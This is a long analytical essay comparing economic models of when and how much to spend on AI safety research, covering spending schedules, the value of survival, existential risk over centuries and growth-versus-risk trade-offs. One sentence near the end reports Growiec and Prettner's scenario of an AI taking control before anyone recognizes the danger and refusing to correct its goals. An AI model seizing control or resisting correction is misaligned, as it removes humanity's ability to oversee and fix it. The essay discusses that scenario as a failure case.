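Cook and Corlouer conclude that donors should spend at least 5 percent of the fund each year, and up to 35 percent in some cases. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement were spending at most 3 percent. The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher the objective is than if the fund spent 2 percent on research and 2 percent on influence every year. Some cells have a range because the essay gives several figures.

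| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.9%) | 5–9% (+1.6%) |

Shorter timelines raise spending at every level of difficulty, but the effect of difficulty depends on the timeline. When the problem is hard, the fund should spend faster than it would on easier problems if the median is 2030, but slower if the median is 2040 or 2050. This is probably because a planner facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. With decades to go, the fund can grow first and spend enough to get past the flat part later, but eight years leaves little time for growth.

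The size of the gain from the best schedule matters as much as the spending rates themselves. If the problem is hard and the median is 2050, the best schedule beats spending 4 percent a year by only 1.6 percent, so a donor who believes this has little reason to worry much about timing. Cook and Corlouer also find that the best schedule usually does 5 to 15 percent better than a default of spending what the fund earns. That default isn't especially cautious, because they assume the fund grows 20 percent a year at first and 8.5 percent eventually. Under those assumptions, a fund that spends 12 percent a year is at least about as large in 2030 as in 2022.

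A later addition to the essay makes a weaker case for haste. Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible, instead of fixing them, and looked for the spending rule that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rule was about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. He used few samples and called the results preliminary, but for someone unsure of the inputs, these numbers are probably a better starting point than 35 percent.

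In the model, a warning that lets the funder spend 10 percent of the fund in the last six months before AI arrives raises the objective by 36 percent, and one that lets the funder spend 20 percent in the last year raises it by 56 percent. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also makes it optimal to spend faster beforehand. This may be because the prospect acts like extra wealth, which also speeds up spending.

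### When saving for a late arrival wins

Cook and Corlouer find that a planner who expects AI soon should save for a late arrival only if several conditions all hold. The chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the fund can reach within a few decades. The date weight must fall slowly. Influence must also either stay affordable or matter little, because otherwise saved money buys less and less of the influence the planner needs.

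In the earlier example, where the chance of success starts at 0.1 percent, reaching even odds takes 69 more units of preparedness. The planner can get there largely through research because $\rho$ is 0.8, which makes research a good substitute for influence. If the fund could not reach the steep part of the curve this century, steadier spending would be better than saving for a late push.

Even with a median of 2050, the best plan may be to spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this case because donors who wait lose the option of spending early.

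### The inputs four years later

The 2022 results depend on that year's forecasts and fortunes. In October 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was 18 years away, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after 2072. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, about 6 years away. Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years after 2026.

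These forecasts are closest in years remaining to the table's 2030 column, where the median was 8 years away, or fall between that column and the next. This suggests faster spending.

The available funding has also changed. Cook and Corlouer used a starting fund of $4 billion, assuming that about 15 percent of effective altruism's money would go to AI risk. Of the $32.3 billion they counted, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after the essay appeared. In their medium case, halving the fund lowers the objective from 0.317 to 0.219. A much smaller fund should also spend a smaller share each year, which works against the effect of shorter timelines. The spending rates in the 2022 table therefore can't be applied to 2026 without running the model again.

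Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research funded by others, especially if timelines are long. The omission is harmless if others do very little, but the fund's schedule hardly matters if they do a lot. They suggest adding a term for outside research to the equation for $R$, or treating the fund's spending as speeding up progress that would happen anyway. They would also let the returns to spending vary over time, since a shortage of good projects may ease as grantmakers build capacity. To represent policies that delay AI, they would make the distribution of arrival times depend on influence, and they expect influence would matter more for later arrivals.

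### What the objective leaves out

Cook and Corlouer list two problems with the objective. One is that donors may want to spend money on things other than safety, and the model can't compare those things with safety. They suggest using the model only for a budget that a donor has already reserved for AI, or giving some value to money left after AI arrives. Cook has since guessed that this leftover money will most likely be useless, in which case leaving it out of the objective does little harm.

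The second problem is that a transition can go partly well. They suggest either replacing the probability of success, $Q$, with a function of it, or making the payoff depend directly on preparedness and the arrival date. Whether this changes the best schedule depends on what makes a transition go partly well. If a fixed share of failures go partly well, the payoff still rises linearly with $Q$, and the best schedule stays the same.

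If near misses take less research than full success, the best schedule can change a lot. In the earlier S-shaped example with two arrival dates, it was best to spend nothing early when the dates had equal weight. Suppose a near miss is worth half as much as full success, and a 50 percent chance of at least a near miss takes half as much research as a 50 percent chance of full success. The best share to spend early then rises from zero to about 60 percent, because a modest amount of early research can produce a near miss even when it is too little for full success.

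MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that intermediate outcomes undermine Bostrom's rule in general. They split the effect of an action $x$, compared with doing nothing useful, into two parts:

$$\Delta EV=(P_x-P_b)\,K_b+P_x\,(K_x-K_b).$$

$P$ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and $b$ marks the baseline. Maxipok counts only the change in $P$. In one example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 percent less valuable. The change in $P$ contributes a gain of 0.01 and the change in $K$ a loss of 0.05, so maxipok favours a plan that makes things worse overall.

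The rule is safe if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, because then $K$ hardly varies. Bostrom has suggested that this may be so because any sufficiently good civilization might drift towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. They also expect different groups to divide up the resources of space, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, adds that someone unsure whether the future is all-or-nothing should average over both possibilities, which puts some probability on intermediate values. That last argument is hard to rebut, but it only matters for a safety budget if some of the money could improve the future in other ways. A fund that can only reduce the chance of catastrophe loses little by following the rule.

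Cook and Corlouer do not list losses to people alive today. Their planner cannot change when AI arrives, so the only such loss is whatever else the money could have done for people now. In their medium case, an extra $400 million raises the probability of a safe transition by 1.5 percentage points. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people. Multiplying these figures gives about nine years of life saved per dollar, without counting future generations. The estimate treats every failure as extinction and relies on very rough inputs, so it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If it were too high by that much, saving a year of life would still cost only about $11.

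If a planner can also postpone AI, an objective that weights all dates equally favors any delay that makes a safe transition even slightly more likely, however many people die waiting. Bostrom (2003) noted that people who care mainly about those already alive would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) modelled the timing of superintelligence from that point of view and found that even a high probability of catastrophe was often worth accepting.

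## Maximizing expected value after AI arrives

A planner who cares how good the future is after a safe transition replaces the score of 1 for success with a value, $V$. With failure still at 0 and every arrival date counting equally, the objective is

$$J=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(S(t))\,V\,dt.$$

A constant $V$ cancels, so $V$ affects timing only if it varies with the arrival date or with what the planner spends. $V$ might depend on how much money is left when AI arrives, how good the future is after that, or how long civilization lasts.

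### Money left when AI arrives

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens measures the value of AI arriving safely by the money left to spend afterwards. His planner represents all the donors who support AI safety research. Once a decade, for two centuries, she decides how much of a common fund to spend, and the rest earns a return. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. The planner doesn't know when AI will arrive or how much research will be enough. Dickens gives both quantities a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so someone whose median arrival date is 30 years away can still take a 300-year wait seriously.

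If enough research exists when AI arrives, humanity survives and the payoff is the logarithm of the remaining money. Otherwise everyone dies and the payoff is 0. The success function is therefore the chance that the research needed is no more than $S$:

$$Q(S)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln S-\ln m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $m$ is the median requirement, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

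Suppose for a moment that the planner knows the arrival date. She has $M$ to divide between research, $x$, and money for afterwards, so she maximizes $Q(x)\,V(M-x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q'V=QV'$, or

$$\frac{Q'}{Q}=\frac{V'}{V}.$$

At the optimum, the last dollar of research raises the chance of success by the same percentage as it lowers the value of success, $V$. If the chance is 50 percent, one more percentage point is a 2 percent gain, so the planner should give up as much as 2 percent of $V$ for it. At 90 percent, one more point is worth only 1.1 percent of $V$.

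When the arrival date is uncertain, a dollar spent at date $s$ adds to the research stock from then on, but leaves the fund smaller by $e^{r(t-s)}$ dollars at each later date $t$. While spending is positive, the best schedule satisfies

$$\int_s^\infty p\,Q\,V\left[\frac{Q'}{Q}-e^{r(t-s)}\frac{V'}{V}\right]dt=0.$$

The percentage gain and loss now have to match only on average, with each arrival date weighted by $pQV$, its contribution to the objective.

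Dickens solved the model by computer. With a median arrival date of 2050, which surveys at the time suggested, spending peaks at about 3 percent of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, the planner spends 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that if AI still hasn't arrived. With a median 100 years away, the planner spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Ord's 2026 median, 12 years away, is closest to the ten-year case.

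Even that case only reaches the bottom of the 5 to 35 percent range that Cook and Corlouer recommend. The objective probably explains part of the gap, although the two models also differ in how money becomes research. Dickens's earlier version, which minimized the chance of extinction, is a cleaner comparison. It gave leftover money no value, so $V'$ was zero and the only reason to save was to buy research later. Its planner therefore spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything. In the newer version, the planner never spends everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

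Dickens switched because he thought the first version made the question too easy, since a planner who can buy only safety should obviously spend a lot on it. Short timelines still speed up spending in the newer version, and he considers this result stronger because it holds even when money has another use. The spending rates are less reliable because they depend on the unit of money. A fund of \$4 billion has a logarithm of 1.4 if the planner counts in billions and 22 if she counts in dollars. Extinction scores 0 either way, so changing the unit changes how much worse extinction is than survival.

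To make that choice visible, write the value of success as

$$V=G+\ln L,$$

where $L$ is the money left as a share of the original fund, and $G$ is how much better it is to survive with the fund intact than to go extinct. Now return to the earlier example in which AI arrives in year 5 or year 20. Let the median research requirement be a fifth of the original fund, with $\sigma=1$, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

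| Value of survival, $G$ | Share of fund spent by year 5 | Share of the rest spent by year 20 | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (fund counted in billions) | 21% | 22% | 75% |
| 22 (fund counted in dollars) | 60% | 49% | 92% |
| Leftover money has no value | 84% | 100% | 95% |

With $G$ at 1.4, the planner accepts a 25 percent chance of extinction to keep most of her money. Few people who give to AI safety would endorse that trade. If a safe arrival is valuable mainly because it preserves humanity's long future, $G$ is very large, and the best schedule is close to the one that ignores leftover money.

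Extra money may also be worthless after AI arrives. Dickens acknowledges that AI might change the economy so radically that its earlier state no longer matters, or make altruists' capital relatively useless. Extra investment might instead give AI a useful head start. If the planner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that extra money will do nothing, the expected value of success is $G+0.1\ln L$. Multiplying by 10 gives $10G+\ln L$, so she should behave as if survival mattered ten times as much. In the first row of the table, this raises the share spent by year 5 from 21 to 54 percent. Cook's guess that leftover money will probably be useless therefore moves a planner much closer to the simpler objective, even if he is far from certain.

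The same payoff has a strange effect when Dickens applies the model to labour. He assumes the community has 1 percent of the labour it needs, recruitment and training earn a 20 percent return, and the median date for AI's arrival is 2050. Under the best plan, the community does no direct research before 2050, then uses about 30 percent of each decade's labour for it. When he lets researchers keep working in later decades, the community returns almost entirely to recruitment after 2080. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. Part of the problem may be that the objective oddly rewards having workers left over when AI arrives.

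### How good survival is

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long-run future have concentrated too much on making sure there is one. He treats the value of the future as $Q\times F$, where $Q$ is the chance of surviving and $F$ is the quality of the future if humanity survives, which he calls flourishing. MacAskill (2026) defines these terms in *Supplement*, written with Philip Trammell. A quality of 100 percent is the value of one of the best feasible futures, at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks possible. Surviving means that nothing happens this century to practically guarantee a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that leaves a future worth 2 percent of the best therefore counts as surviving, though it would be a failure in most safety models.

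MacAskill's illustrative numbers are an 80 percent chance of survival and a quality of 10 percent, so the future is worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Raising quality to its maximum would bring it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 percent would be as good as eliminating the risk.

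For a fund that can buy only safety, none of this changes the schedule unless $F$ depends on when AI arrives. In that case, $F$ acts as a weight on each arrival date, as with Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

The split matters more if the planner can also buy quality. She then maximizes $Q(x)F(y)$ from a shared budget, and the best division again satisfies $Q'/Q=F'/F$. With MacAskill's numbers, raising survival by one percentage point increases expected value by 1.25 percent, as does raising quality by an eighth of a point. How much this shifts the budget depends on how much quality a dollar buys, which MacAskill thinks is the weakest part of the argument. He guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel.

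A new field takes years to become useful, so MacAskill thinks work on quality looks comparatively better if AI is at least three years away. Some of the problems, such as who gets the resources of deep space, will become pressing only once AI is advancing very quickly. By then much more AI labour will be available, and early human work may be irrelevant. But some decisions may be hard to reverse, and early work can affect how people later use AI on these questions. MacAskill suggests that many people should build up skills or savings now and contribute once there are better opportunities. A commenter on Ord's essay, though very uncertain, doubted both that much of the work should aim at better futures and that such work has more leverage when AI comes later.

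Even for a fund that buys only safety, the relevant quality is that of the worlds its research saves, which may be worse than average. MacAskill gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a quality of 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world has a quality of 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Average quality is 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that it was in the badly run world, so the expected quality of the world they saved is 1.9 percent.

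If this correction is the same at every date, it only rescales the payoff. If it applies only to early arrivals, saving a late world is worth about five times as much as saving an early one. In the two-date example with logarithmic returns and no value for leftover money, that lowers the best share to spend early from 60 to 15 percent. An argument in the other direction is that if very little computing power is enough for advanced AI, the transition will probably be faster and more dangerous, but each unit of computing power will also produce more value afterward. MacAskill finds this less convincing, though he calls the matter debatable.

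### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Their effect on the objective depends on whether they follow failure or success. If failure can bring vast suffering, its value falls below zero and the gap between success and failure widens. The same happens without suffering if, as MacAskill notes, an AI takeover fills space with worthless structures and displaces aliens who would have used the resources well.

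Widening the gap between success and failure equally at every date doesn't change the spending schedule of a fund that can buy only safety. If leftover money has value, a failure worth $-D$ has the same effect as raising $G$ to $G+D$. The planner spends more on research because success also avoids a loss of $D$.

Suffering after a successful transition has the opposite effect because it lowers the average value of success. If nine in ten successes are worth 1 and the tenth is worth −9, the average is zero. A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that future humans could be so different from us that we should expect their future to be neutral on average, since people may modify themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressure may select their beliefs. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the Better Futures essays with MacAskill, replied that they had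 left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore.

If success and extinction are both worth zero, every schedule for preventing extinction does equally well, and only work that improves the future has value. If success is worth less than extinction, preventing extinction does harm. MacAskill assumes average quality is positive, but warns that it could be negative in the worlds that people save. Changing the qualities in his example to 22 and −2 percent keeps the average at 10 percent but makes the expected quality of a saved world −0.8 percent.

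Safety research can still do good in this case, because it can prevent outcomes other than extinction. If the average success is worth −1 and the average failure −5, preventing a failure is worth 4. A planner worried about suffering therefore has to ask which failures her research prevents and what happens instead. If a little research mostly turned extinctions into terrible near misses, while a lot of research produced real successes, the first few dollars would do harm, and she would have a reason to save until she could afford the full amount.

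### Risk after a safe arrival

The value of success also depends on how long civilization lasts once AI has arrived. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction, and nothing after extinction has value. The expected value of the future is

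$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, which adds up to $v/r$. The gain is

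$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When risk is higher, the same fractional cut saves more lives this century, but the future it protects is shorter by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Thorstad concludes that believing the risk is high does not strengthen the case for reducing it, and that no reduction confined to this century can be worth more than one century.

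The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries. Assuming that later centuries become more valuable raises these figures, but mostly for people who think risk is low.

| How value grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to the century's number | 0.5 | 50 |
| In proportion to its square | 4.5 | 49,950 |

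In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) challenges the estimates of enormous value that often support maximizing the probability of success. He argues that avoiding one catastrophe doesn't secure the billion years needed for the $10^{16}$ future lives Bostrom counts. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average no more than about two in a million.

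Thorstad makes a similar point about work on a single kind of risk when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had used one of their three methods to estimate that a \$250 billion biosecurity programme would cost between \$18 and \$50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century, the estimate rose to between \$7,100 and \$20,000.

The main reply is that risk is high now but will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, often called the time of perils. If that period lasts $N$ centuries and the future after it is worth $V_{\text{safe}}$, the same cut is worth

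$$fv\big[1-(1-r)^N\big]+f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always smaller than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. Suppose risk is 20 percent a century now and will fall to 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries if the danger ends with this century, 16 if it lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's 2022 paper, compares this with a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

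Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who expect humanity to become wiser rarely explain how that would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel between them. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety, more seriously. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who think risk is high blame new technology. He also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety.

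Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for scheduling AI safety research, that safe AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If it does, $N$ is short, and success in this one transition is very valuable. Nobody knows whether it will, but even a small chance greatly raises the expected value of safety work. If there is a 10 percent chance that safe AI lowers risk to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries, compared with 0.1 under Thorstad's model alone. Almost all of that expected value comes from the optimistic case, so a planner who distrusts small chances of huge payoffs may not accept the estimate.

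In *Technical Report*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to use years instead of centuries and to allow several dangerous periods. AI is a possible first one, and later ones could come from the dying sun or hostile aliens. If each year has the same value, adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 18 percent under the report's default numbers. Assumptions about growth matter far more, since with one dangerous period, letting value grow with the cube of time makes the same action about six million times as valuable.

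These disagreements affect how much to spend on safety more than when to spend it. Under constant risk, the future after a safe arrival has the same expected length whether AI comes in 2030 or 2060, so $V$ is the same at both dates and cancels out of the timing decision. If the planner can also buy other goods, later risk changes the total spent on safety. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, suppose one century is worth as much as the other goods the whole budget could buy. Raising later risk from 9 to 17 percent a century then roughly halves both $V$ and the safety budget, without changing the split between early and late spending.

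The best timing changes if the risk after AI arrives depends on when it arrives. If institutions improve while the world waits for AI, the risk after arrival might be 4 percent a century if AI comes early and 2 percent if it comes late. A late success is then worth twice as much as an early one, and the best early share falls from 60 to 35 percent. A drop in risk on a fixed date unrelated to AI isn't enough to change the timing. A later arrival would leave less danger ahead, but humanity would first have to survive the extra years of waiting. These effects cancel if each year is equally dangerous before and after arrival and nearly all the value comes after the danger ends.

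Research can also change $V$ directly if what makes the transition safe also helps people manage later risks. The product $Q(S)V(S)$ then replaces $Q(S)$ in the spending rule, and research beyond what the transition needs still has value. If money could reduce those later risks after AI arrives, the planner would have a reason to save some, and the $G$ and $\ln L$ in Dickens's payoff would represent something more concrete than wealth.

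## Maximizing welfare weighted by survival

A planner can also add up how well people live in each year, weighting each year by the chance that they are still alive to enjoy it. The objective is then

$$W=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,M(t)\,u(c(t))\,dt,$$

where $c(t)$ is consumption, $u$ is the utility people get from it, $\rho$ is the yearly rate of pure time preference and $M(t)$ is the chance of surviving to date $t$. Death counts as zero utility.

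How much risk the planner accepts depends heavily on whose survival $M$ describes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses humanity's survival, so $M$ falls only when there is a risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive today, so $M$ also falls as they die of old age. This largely explains why Growiec and Prettner's planner will not accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for explosive growth, while Bostrom's accepts a risk of up to 97 percent for much longer lives.

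In the simplest case, every year of humanity's existence counts as 1 and there is no time preference. The objective is then humanity's expected lifetime. If a safe transition gives humanity $L$ more years on average, and a failed one gives it none, then

$$\int_0^\infty M(t)\,dt=\int_0^\infty \big(1-P(t)\big)\,dt+L\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(S(t))\,dt.$$

Research doesn't change the first term, which is the expected wait for AI, and $L$ only rescales the second. For a fixed fund, maximizing expected lifetime therefore gives the same schedule as maximizing the probability of success. This objective can't determine how large the fund should be, because giving up consumption doesn't reduce expected lifetime.

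### What safety costs

Once consumption counts, research has a price, and the planner has to choose how much to do in total as well as when. The answer depends on the curvature of utility. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula from economics,

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},$$

which becomes $\ln c$ when $\gamma=1$. Consumption is a multiple of the subsistence level, where utility is zero. A higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If $\gamma$ is above 1, utility can never exceed $1/(\gamma-1)$, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most estimates from individual behaviour support.

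To compare consumption with survival, define

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}.$$

For small changes, someone would give up $v$ percent of a year's consumption to raise the chance of living through that year by one percentage point. As people grow richer, $v$ rises, because another year of life is worth at least as much as before while the last dollar of consumption is worth less.

Suppose AI arrives in ten years, and surviving its arrival is worth 30 more years at today's standard of living. Each 1 percent increase in research adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, so doubling research adds about 0.7 points. The planner spends the same share $s$ of consumption on research every year and maximizes

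$$10\,u\big((1-s)c\big)+0.3\,u(c)\ln s.$$

The table gives $v$, with the best share to spend in brackets.

| Consumption ÷ subsistence | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=1.5$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 (8%) | 6.9 (16%) | 19 (29%) |
| 200 | 5.3 (14%) | 26 (38%) | 199 (67%) |
| 2,000 | 7.6 (19%) | 87 (62%) | 1,999 (88%) |

The inputs are invented, but in general richer people spend a larger share on safety, and that share rises much faster when utility is strongly curved. Economists first used this idea to explain health spending. As Bostrom summarizes it, Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that societies spend more of their income on extending life as they grow richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that, depending on curvature, it can be best to slow economic growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives.

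In the example, the logarithm makes the first dollar of research extremely productive, so even a poor society spends something. If the first dollars have only a limited effect, spending can be zero until income passes a threshold. Suppose spending 1 percent of a year's consumption on research lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and survival is again worth 30 years. The research is then worth funding only if $v$ is above 3.3. The income threshold is about 28 times subsistence for logarithmic utility, 7 times for $\gamma=1.5$ and 4 times for $\gamma=2$.

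### Spending as incomes rise

Rising incomes are a reason to do more of the work later, when giving up a dollar hurts less. The earlier spending rule can show how strong this reason is. Instead of drawing on a fund that earns interest, society now pays for research out of each year's consumption, and money that doesn't go to research gets consumed that year. If consumption grows at rate $g$ and AI's arrival has a constant hazard rate $h$, the welfare cost of spending a dollar falls at the rate $h+\rho+\gamma g$. That sum replaces the interest rate $r$:

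$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left[h+\rho+\gamma g-\frac{p\,w\,V\,Q'}{\lambda}\right].$$

$V$ is the value of success and $\lambda$ is the shadow value of research. If research spending is too small to change $Q'$ and $V$ is constant, the fraction equals $h+\rho$, so spending grows at the rate $\gamma g/(1-\eta)$. With 2 percent growth and $\eta=0.5$, spending grows 4 percent a year under logarithmic utility, 6 percent if $\gamma=1.5$, and 8 percent if $\gamma=2$.

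The growth rate of spending does not depend on the hazard rate of AI's arrival, because two effects cancel. When AI is likely to come soon, spending planned for later is less likely to help, but society is also less likely to have to pay for it.

Diminishing returns work against this growth. Suppose the stock of research grows by 7 percent a year, doubling in a decade. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the stock, each extra unit of research becomes 7 percent less useful every year. With $\gamma=1.5$, rising incomes contribute only 3 percent. Spending should then fall by about 8 percent a year until the stock grows more slowly. Society should therefore spend more while the field is young than later, even if utility is strongly curved. Safety's share also falls over time in Gan's model of computing power, though for a different reason.

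If AI comes soon, ordinary growth has little time to make safety cheaper. Over the 12 years to Ord's median date, 2 percent growth lowers the welfare cost of a dollar by 30 percent if $\gamma$ is 1.5. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year before it became dangerous, three years of that growth would lower it by 74 percent. The case for waiting would then be much stronger, provided researchers could still do the work quickly enough.

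### When growth itself is dangerous

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) and a 2021 model by the economist Philip Trammell have no single arrival date. Instead, economic activity creates a continuing risk of extinction, which society can reduce by buying safety. Growiec and Prettner write the hazard rate in these models as

$$m(t)=\tilde m\,C(t)^{\varepsilon}H(t)^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is consumption and $H$ is the stock of safety goods. The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and $\beta$ how strongly safety goods lower it. If the two exponents are equal, safety goods have to grow faster than consumption for the risk to fall.

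Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2025 version replaces safety goods with the share of output that society gives up to reduce risk. Growiec and Prettner report that humanity can avoid eventual extinction in that model only if the share it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Consumption can still grow if output grows faster than that share shrinks.

A simplified version shows when a planner would choose this. Suppose output is $y$, society consumes a share $z$ of it, and the hazard rate is $\tilde m\,y^{\varepsilon}z^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\varepsilon$. Surviving is worth $L$ years at the current level of utility. At each date the planner maximizes this year's utility minus the expected loss from extinction, $u(zy)-m\,L\,u(c)$, treating the value of survival as given. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives

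$$m=\frac{1}{\beta\,L\,v(c)}.$$

The planner accepts a hazard inversely proportional to $v$. With $\beta=1$ and $L=30$, a society at 20 times subsistence accepts a yearly risk of 1.1 percent if utility is logarithmic and 0.48 percent if $\gamma$ is 1.5. At 2,000 times subsistence, these risks fall to 0.44 and 0.038 percent.

Humanity can survive in the long run only if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. With logarithmic utility and steady growth, the risk falls too slowly, and extinction is eventually certain. With $\gamma=1.5$ and consumption growing by 2 percent a year from 20 times subsistence, humanity has about a 66 percent chance of surviving forever. If consumption grows by 4 percent a year, the chance is 81 percent, because humanity sooner becomes rich enough to buy safety.

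Aschenbrenner's main argument for growth is that risk first rises while people are too poor to spend much on safety, then falls as they grow richer, and faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Growiec and Prettner note two ways this could fail. Countries might not coordinate on spending on safety, or an AI might take control before anyone recognizes the danger and then refuse to correct its goals. In their version of the second case, nothing reduces the risk and extinction is eventually certain.

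Thorstad's objection that AI risk comes from new technology more than from consumption also limits how well these models apply to AI safety research. If growth brings transformative AI forward by ten years, the world will be no richer when it arrives than it would have been otherwise, and will have had ten fewer years for research that must be done in stages.

### How much risk to accept for growth

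In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the planner chooses how long to run AI, which speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at rate $g$ and carries a yearly extinction risk $\delta$. If the planner turns it off, consumption stays constant and the risk ends. Running AI a little longer raises consumption in every later year, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$ per year. It also puts all later utility at risk, which costs $\delta\,u(c)$ per year. The planner should therefore keep AI running while

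$$v(c)<\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the limit on $v$ is 10. A society that starts at 20 times subsistence runs AI for 70 years if utility is logarithmic, accepting a 50 percent total risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, it stops after 6 years, with a total risk of 6 percent. If $\gamma$ is 2, it never starts, because $v$ is already 19.

Growiec and Prettner ask a related question: how much immediate risk would a planner accept to get a safe AI that makes the economy grow much faster forever? Without AI in control, their economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With safe AI, it grows by 5 to 40 percent. The planner accepts a risk of extinction up to

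$$1-\frac{W_{\text{no AI}}}{W_{\text{safe AI}}}.$$

At 30 percent growth and 3 percent time preference, the maximum acceptable extinction risk is 45 percent for logarithmic utility, 0.28 percent for $\gamma=1.5$ and about 0.001 percent for $\gamma=2$. At $\gamma=0.7$, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because the welfare from fast growth is infinite. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the growth rate has little effect on the acceptable risk. Raising growth from 5 to 40 percent increases the acceptable risk from 0.11 to 0.30 percent at $\gamma=1.5$, compared with an increase from 9 to 53 percent for logarithmic utility.

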